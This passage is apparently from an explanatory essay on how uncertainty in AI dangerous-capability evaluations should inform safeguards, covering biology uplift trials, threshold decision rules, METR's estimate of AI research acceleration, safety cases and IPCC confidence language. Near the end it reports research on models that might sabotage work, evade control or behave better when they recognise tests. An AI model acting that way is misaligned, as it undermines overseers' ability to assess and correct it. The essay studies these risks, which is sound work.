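Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect with far fewer people. They gave biology problems to two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people, who worked on a computer with or without AI models. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is about 3.4 times 5%.

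Their interval is narrower partly because each of the 10 people worked through many questions, alternating between working with and without models. This gives a much more precise estimate for questions of that kind, though 10 people are still a small sample of novices. On one of the eight benchmarks, people with models did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key research paper.

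The two studies are compatible, because a model may help people a great deal with answering questions about laboratory work and only a little with doing it. The models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have.

### Later models

The trial's intervals apply to the models its participants used, and adding participants would not extend the results to later models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND have since reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many failures on one core task began at a planning step that needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with access to models as getting that step right.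 The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise caution against relying on users' lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

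Much of the recent evidence comes from tests without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. Neither test measures how much a model would help a novice in a real laboratory.

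Repeating the trial at the same size might not settle whether models help. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 11% of people with models to succeed by 2030. If they are right and the internet group stays at 6.6%, a trial of 153 people would have about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. A trial with 90% power would need about 700 people in each group.

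## Comparing an uncertain result with a capability threshold

When a capability threshold lies inside the interval, the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards without knowing which side of the threshold the model is on.

### Three rules for a range that straddles the threshold

The simplest rule is to add safeguards only if the point estimate is above the threshold. A more cautious rule is to add them unless the evaluators can rule out, at a stated confidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Under an expected-loss rule, the developer adds safeguards if the chance of crossing, multiplied by the loss the safeguards would prevent, exceeds the loss they would cause.

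Safeguards are worth having when the chance of crossing the threshold, p, is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of the safeguards and L is the loss they would prevent if it is crossed. This is because adding them costs C for certain, while going without them means an average loss of p × L. If the loss is 50 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%.

L includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent 60% of a harm that is 50 times their cost, C, then L is 30 times C and the developer should act if p is above 3.3%. If harm keeps growing beyond the threshold (convex harm), the developer should replace p × L with the average avoidable harm across all capability levels.

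The table applies the rules to the invented scale from earlier, with a threshold of 70 and a loss 50 times the cost. "No view" means every score seemed equally plausible before the test.

| Reading and standard error | Expected beforehand | Chance of crossing | Act on point estimate? | Act unless ruled out at 95%? | Act on expected loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, error 10 | No view | 0.6% | No | No | No |
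| 50, error 10 | No view | 2.3% | No | No | Yes |
| 50, error 20 | No view | 16% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50, error 20 | About 30, give or take 10 | 0.003% | No | Yes | No |

In the second row, the 95% upper bound is 66, which rules out a crossing at that confidence level, but the remaining 2.3% chance of one is still too high for a loss this large. In the last row, the test alone can't rule out a crossing, but earlier evidence makes one very unlikely.

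When the evaluators have no prior view, failing to rule out a crossing at 95% confidence means the chance of a crossing is above 5%. A 5% cut-off is right if the loss from failing to act on a crossing is 20 times the cost of acting. Following the point estimate means acting only when the chance is above 50%, which is right only if the loss is twice the cost. A developer who believes the loss is 50 times the cost should require 98% confidence before ruling out a crossing. Choosing a confidence level is therefore partly a judgement about how bad the harm would be.

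Companies have mostly not made that judgement explicit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include a safety margin. On the invented scale, a developer who acts when there is a 2% chance that the true score is above the threshold needs a margin of about 21 points if the standard error is 10, and 41 points if it is 20. A fixed margin would therefore be too small for an imprecise test and stricter than necessary for a precise one.

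The expected-loss rule is only as good as its estimate of the loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loss for each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. It subtracts the harm that would occur without AI and scales the result by how the developer releases the model, since published weights allow more misuse than access for vetted customers. The paper describes its cyber inputs as illustrative and finds the evidence on biology too thin to support a number.

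Uncertainty about the loss doesn't always prevent a decision. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a model above the threshold would add 1% to that, and safeguards costing $100 million a year would prevent all of it. The avoidable loss is then $5 billion a year, or 50 times the cost of the safeguards, with a range of 10 to 100 times. On the central estimate, the developer should add the safeguards if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 2%. That cutoff is 10% at the low end of the loss range and 1% at the high end. A 16% chance is above the cutoff across the whole range, but a 2.3% chance is below it if the loss is near the low end.

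In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative while still accounting for uncertainty. They propose Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities to link factors such as a model's skill and the number of attacks. Each new test result then updates both the risk estimate and its uncertainty.

A developer can also keep the safeguards on and test further. With a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, a perfect test would show that the safeguards were unnecessary 97.7% of the time. The test would be worth up to 97.7% of the safeguards' cost, provided the result came before the developer had to pay for them.

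### Safeguards switched on without proof

In 2025, two companies acted because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a set of measures against the theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models.

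In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

Both companies released their products with the extra safeguards in place, which shows that a developer can act on an uncertain result without waiting for proof of danger. Their decisions aren't evidence of how likely the danger was, and a company that adds safeguards because of an uncertain result still has to say what result would have allowed it to leave them off.

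### How companies word uncertain results

Recent reports often acknowledge uncertainty without giving its size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

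Anthropic's summary of that judgement has no interval, no probability and no description of a result that would have ruled out crossing the threshold. Someone applying the expected-loss rule can't tell from it whether the chance of crossing is 1% or 30%.

Elsewhere in the same summary, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It makes sense for uncertainty to raise the estimate of a risk that had seemed remote, because such risks are easily underestimated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses similar wording in the headings of its main claims, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". Readers can compare such words with a 2% cut-off only if the company attaches numbers to them.

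In June, METR (2026) reported that it had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but had failed to get one. It said it would need more hard tasks to find an upper bound by testing alone. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) wrote of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

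OpenAI and Google DeepMind left similar gaps in 2025. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what result would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through key bottlenecks in making weapons. Google DeepMind published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

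Critics argued that year that most of these reports did not support the companies' claims of safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still considered the model below its threshold. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for biological weapons without explaining how it reached that conclusion from the test results.

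The critics also thought that weak elicitation had lowered some scores. Google DeepMind's score on one AI research evaluation rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of another benchmark, where METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. (Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.)

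Readers could not have used those reports to decide whether a threshold had been ruled out. But the criticism doesn't show that the models were dangerous, because a badly supported conclusion can still be correct.

METR (2026) made a similar complaint in May 2026, after reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic has since given METR a private version of its August report and let it publish a review. This partly answers the demand for outside scrutiny, but does not by itself specify what would rule out a threshold.

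### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, so it is easier to compare with an estimate than most thresholds are. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), one way to meet it is to make two years of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

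In November, METR published its estimate of the actual pace at which Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

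METR's assessment contains three ranges that are easy to confuse:

| Estimate of the speed-up | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2, METR's overall judgement | 1.3 to 3 | Values near either end would not have surprised the team |
| 1.9, main benchmark analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for errors in the models' scores |
| Other benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under different assumptions |

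METR attached no confidence level to the first of these, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a confidence interval. The benchmark interval is a true confidence interval but covers only part of the error. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it doesn't account for the choice of models. The 1.1 to 2.9 range comes mostly from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

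If we treat the benchmark interval as a lognormal distribution, the chance that the speed-up exceeds 2 is about 40% when we estimate the spread from the upper half of the interval, or 56% when we estimate it from both ends. The width of the interval matters less than usual because the estimate is so close to the threshold. Halving the spread would lower the 40% only to 30%.

The choice of models matters more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. With the same spread around 1.4, the chance of exceeding 2 is only about 4%. METR offered two explanations for the gap. The benchmark may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

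A developer using the benchmark's point estimate of 1.9 would conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold. A developer who required the evaluators to rule out a speed-up of 2 would act, since the interval extends to 2.8. A developer using the expected-loss rule would also act if the avoidable loss were 50 times the cost of safeguards, because even the 4% chance is above the break-even probability of 2%.

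However, METR's baseline may not match Anthropic's. METR compared the current pace with the average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI helped much. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold speed-up by Anthropic's. Brinsa also mentions that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

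In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. The policy's other main condition is that AI accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would comfortably meet this condition, but described the estimate as quite uncertain.

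Doubling progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Computing power contributes to progress too, so Cotra estimates that for AI to double progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding those improvements, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Squaring also widens the uncertainty, so a range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.7 to 9. Evaluators can't test a threshold for one of these quantities with an estimate of another.

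Anthropic's statements changed during the autumn. Its public August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. "Less than 2" covers that figure but would also cover 1.1, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

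METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These judgements are compatible, since a claim with a 40% chance of being true is plausible but still less likely than not.

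In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner explains that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

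It makes sense to let a forecast trigger this kind of threshold, because benchmark scores for new models reflect research that has already happened, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast also has an error bar, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

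METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, but readers can check little beyond the benchmark analyses, which give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who trust METR can adopt its estimate, but those who rely only on the public evidence should be less certain than METR was.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. That may be right, but METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

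*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported the findings, and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, later said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

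### Whether counting uncertainty would block every release

Developers could object that these tests will always be imprecise, so counting uncertainty against a model would block every release. Doing so might also penalize honest reporting, because a company that published a wide interval could face restrictions that a company publishing "5%" with no interval would avoid.

The first part of the objection is weaker when a threshold triggers safeguards rather than a ban. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone with additional safeguards, and limited Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, to vetted users. At its threshold for faster AI research, Anthropic's policy calls for measures that don't by themselves stop a release, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats.

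Safeguards still have drawbacks, which the expected-loss rule takes into account. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests because it chose a wider safety margin. If safeguards would prevent a loss only five times as large as the one they cause, a developer should use them when the chance of crossing the threshold is above 20%, so a 16% chance isn't enough.

The objection is much stronger against the rule-out rule when the test is too small to rule anything out, because the developer then has to add safeguards whatever the result. But a larger test could show that the model is below the threshold, so the rule gives developers a reason to run one. The point-estimate rule gives them no such reason and rewards those whose poor tools keep the score low.

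The worry that wide intervals penalize honest developers is harder to answer. A developer can run thousands of attempts with weak tools, get a low score with a narrow interval, and not disclose that the tools were weak. A competitor that admits the same weakness widens its own interval and may have to add safeguards. A regulator could reduce the first developer's advantage by making the same allowance for weak elicitation in every result, unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared measurement procedure that outsiders can audit, which would also make it harder for developers to benefit from not disclosing weak tools.

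### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for limits and uncertainties in their assessments, such as weak elicitation, as well as for later gains in capability and doubts about the safeguards. The companies must also explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

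The code does not set a confidence level or a margin size, so a company can still choose any of the three rules if it can justify the choice. Signing the code is voluntary, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to assess catastrophic risk. The law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require error bars, a safety margin or a particular response when a result is uncertain.

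SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that described an inconclusive test as proof of safety might breach that rule. Developers that redact documents the law requires them to publish must describe the redactions, justify them as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years.

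Developers can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to add safeguards unless it could rule out a capability at 95% confidence would give regulators something definite to check, unlike one that promised only to respond "as appropriate".

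## Stating confidence in a safety case

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to explain why it thinks the model is safe enough. If the reason is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, the safety case is an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as the ones developers relied on most at the time.

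### From a test score to "no unacceptable risk"

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyber attacks. It starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and replaces it with narrower claims until it reaches one that a test can support.

1. The developer separates known types of attack from novel ones. Nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, so for those it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.
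2. For known types, it lists the easiest ways the model could lead to harm, such as helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. It picks proxy tasks, here hacking puzzles that need similar skills, and works out how apprentices would score on them.
4. It tests the model and claims that the model scored no higher than an apprentice.

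Each step also depends on an assumption. The list of attacks must be complete, the puzzles must predict real attacks, and the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain incapable even if it learns or people modify it after release.

A wide interval affects the fourth step, where the developer needs the upper bound on the model's success rate to be below the apprentices' rate. The apprentices' rate has an error bar too. If apprentices succeed in 8 of 20 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. An upper bound of 30% for the model is below the apprentices' point estimate of 40%, but the model might still match them.

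In this template, a claim is either established or not, so a precise result and a very imprecise one could both lead to the same claim, "the model can't do this". Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving each claim a probability.

### The claim and the argument for it

A safety case can involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability of harm, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that the model enables a major cyber attack. The other is a reviewer's confidence, say 95%, that the argument for that bound is sound.

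*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this second kind to a weather forecaster's record. If 19 of the forecaster's last 20 predictions of sun were right, the forecaster can be about 95% confident in the next one.

Neither of these is the 95% of a confidence interval, which doesn't allow for weak elicitation, badly chosen tasks or mistakes in the reasoning.

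Developers can trade the probability of harm they claim against their confidence in the argument for that claim. A developer could claim that its model poses no cyber risk at all, but have little confidence in the argument. Or it could claim that there is at most a 1% chance of damage above some amount, which is easier to defend.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the cyber argument using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), the method's creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, deliberate attempts to find objections, and the risks that remain.

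The developer claims that it could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and they shut the model down within one more. Each has a side-claim, such as that a rehearsal of the shutdown represents real conditions. The seventh part of the argument is the assumption that the three stages follow each other without delay.

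Barrett and colleagues gave the seven parts invented probabilities between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which gives 17%. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total doubt from 100%, where a part with a probability of 90% has a doubt of 10%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method gives zero.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how certain each part would have to be for the whole to reach 95%. If the 5% of doubt is split equally among seven parts, each gets about 0.7%, so each part needs 99.3% confidence. The product method gives almost the same answer, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, and a full safety case has many more parts. With 50 parts at 99.3% each, the product falls to about 70%.

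Both methods behind these low figures assume that the argument needs every part, and the product method also assumes that the parts are independent. But the same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown, which would then tend to succeed or fail together. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming it. The chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failure, however the parts are related. With Barrett and colleagues' invented figures, the chance that all seven parts hold could be anywhere from zero to 60%, the probability of the weakest part.

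Both methods also penalise thoroughness. A developer who writes down an extra assumption lowers the total, while one who leaves it unstated doesn't.

A second argument for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%. The gain is much smaller if the arguments share a weakness. If half of each argument's 20% comes from the possibility that the same weak elicitation undermined both, the chance that both are unsound is about 11%.

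The product method also shows how much a better test would help. Suppose six parts of an argument are each 99% certain and the seventh is the claim that the model lacks the capability. In the earlier example with a 20% prior, that claim was 97.6% certain after a negative result from the good test and 85.1% certain after one from the poor test. Confidence in the whole argument is then 92% with the good test and 80% with the poor one. Even a perfect test would raise it only to 94%, because the remaining doubt comes from the other six parts.

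### If the argument is wrong

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a 5% chance that a safety case is unsound isn't a 5% chance of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for combining the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer claims a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, a reviewer is 95% confident that the developer's argument is sound, and the risk would be 1 in 10 if the argument were unsound. The total risk is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, which is 0.0051, or about 1 in 200.

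About 98% of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to 1 in a million would still leave the total at about 1 in 200, but raising confidence in the argument to 99% would cut the total to about 1 in 900.

| Confidence in the argument | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 100 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 6,900 |
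| 99% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,900 |

Ord and colleagues wrote about dangers such as asteroid impacts and particle colliders, for which experts often calculate tiny probabilities. In their example, a report gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

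By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That rate can be treated as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety case that a company writes shortly before a release may well be less reliable than a published paper, though these figures don't establish that.

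Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument could, in general, lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. It raises the risk in their cases because the claimed probability is so low that almost any alternative is higher. If a developer instead claimed a 30% risk, and the risk would be 10% if its argument were wrong, a 5% chance that the argument is wrong would lower the total slightly, to 29%.

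The risk if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and a decision can depend on it. In the previous section, a developer whose avoidable loss was 50 times the cost of safeguards needed them if the chance of crossing the threshold exceeded 2%. Suppose its inability argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and would rule out a crossing if sound. If the chance that the model has crossed is 50% when the argument is unsound, the overall chance is 2.5%, and the developer should add the safeguards. If that chance is 20%, the overall chance is 1%, and the developer doesn't need them.

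### How doubt moves a system into a worse safety band

Engineers who assess safety systems, such as the computers that shut down nuclear reactors, have dealt with this problem for longer. They sort these systems into bands called safety integrity levels. A level 2 system fails 0.1% to 1% of the times it has to act, and a level 1 system fails 1% to 10% of the time.

In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) considered an assessor who thinks the most likely failure rate is 0.003, well inside level 2, but isn't sure. They described the assessor's belief with a lognormal distribution and showed that widening it while keeping its peak at 0.003 raises the mean failure rate. The table applies their formulas, with the spread measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the failure rate.

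| Spread | Mean failure rate | Confidence that the system is level 2 or better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.006 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0.026 | 42% |

Above a spread of about 0.9, the mean is in the level 1 band, although the assessor still thinks level 2 is most likely and may be nearly 67% confident in it. The mean is the figure that matters for the next use of the system, because it is the probability of failure after allowing for every failure rate the system might have. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some requirements in IEC 61508, the main international standard, specify only 70% confidence.

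This result depends on keeping the most likely value fixed. If the median stayed at 0.003 instead, the mean would not reach 0.01 until the spread was about 1.55.

They also asked 12 experts to assess a real design. Three had strong doubts and estimated a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that the design was level 2 or better, yet their mean estimate of its failure rate was 0.01, on the boundary between levels 1 and 2.

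Assessors often handle such doubts by claiming less than the evidence suggests. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, doubts about how carefully engineers had developed the protection software reduced the reliability claimed for it by a factor of ten. An AI developer could similarly set a capability threshold below its best estimate of where danger begins. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to protect against attackers who are better than the testers at drawing out a model's abilities.

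Bloomfield and colleagues also worked out the worst case for an expert who will give only one confidence figure. If the expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, the probability of failure is at most x + y − xy. This is the flawed-argument formula with the assumption that failure is certain if the argument is wrong. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which few people could credibly claim. The bound is very pessimistic when a mistake in the argument would make failure only somewhat more likely.

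### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many safety engineers distrust figures like these. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that several of these methods can give implausible results and that their inventors had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute figure for a whole safety case means little.

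Barrett and colleagues recommend using the figures for comparisons, and the seven-part example supports this. They considered the objections that some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks and that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown plan. They assumed that answering the first objection would raise confidence in one part from 60% to 85%, which would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%. They assumed that answering the second would raise confidence in another part from 80% to 90%, which would raise overall confidence from 17% to 20%. The team should therefore work on monitoring first.

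That ranking is more reliable than the 17%, because under the product method the first answer multiplies the total by 85/60 and the second by 90/80, whatever probabilities the other five parts have. The ranking could still be wrong if the team misjudged either of the two parts it compared. But once the team has written the 60% down, a critic can ask for the evidence behind it.

An executive who approves a release has judged that the remaining doubt is small enough, even if no one has put a number on it.

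Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts so that the estimates would be easier to reproduce. The estimates may be more consistent as a result, but they could still be wrong.

For executives, they recommend a single chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the extent of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. A short text should explain the chart and define terms such as "unacceptable risk". In their mock-up the numerical confidence is low, and they think an executive would be right to ask why. The separate ratings let an executive tell a weak argument from a sound one that has many steps.

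They also advise giving the chance of harm ("10% of the time") rather than the chance of safety ("90% of the time"), because the positive version may encourage people to take risks. This precaution is reasonable but could make a small risk seem larger than it is. Giving both figures would avoid that. They want developers to test any chart on its intended readers before relying on it.

### How Anthropic has stated its confidence

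Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work or evade control are among the clearest published examples. They express confidence mostly in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't claiming to meet a risk level set in advance.

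In early 2026, Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed, but thought some of the reasoning was weak and that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. In its full review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record suggested that the risk would be low even if Anthropic's argument failed.

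The August 2026 report, whose main claims Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, states confidence in more detail. Anthropic called the expected harm from one type of hidden misalignment low, but held this "with less confidence" than its claim about another type. Readers can use that ranking to see which claim most needs checking, even without a percentage.

The adjustment for doubt at Sizewell B was quantified, but when Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty, nobody outside the company could tell whether that meant twice the risk or ten times.

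Anthropic argued in the report that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misaligned behaviour, and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If there were a 10% chance that it was false, no amount of evidence for the others could raise confidence in the whole argument above 90%.

Reviewers can also help readers by stating the basis for their opinion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

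## How readers of climate assessments take ranges and confidence terms

AI developers have only recently started publishing phrases such as "very unlikely" and "with less confidence". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has used similar language since 1990, and psychologists have tested how people read it.

### Likelihood and confidence

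*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains the two scales on which the IPCC rates its findings. On the likelihood scale, each term stands for a fixed range of probability for an outcome. "Very likely" means 90% to 100%, for example, and "unlikely" means 0% to 33%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much scientists agree about it.

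"Low confidence" in a projection of two metres of sea-level rise therefore means that the evidence for it is thin or disputed, and the chance of two metres could still be substantial. But in everyday speech, people who have low confidence that a train will arrive expect it not to. The guidance makes this confusion more likely because it advises authors to give an event a likelihood only when their confidence is high, so when the evidence is weak, a reader looking for a probability may find only the word "low".

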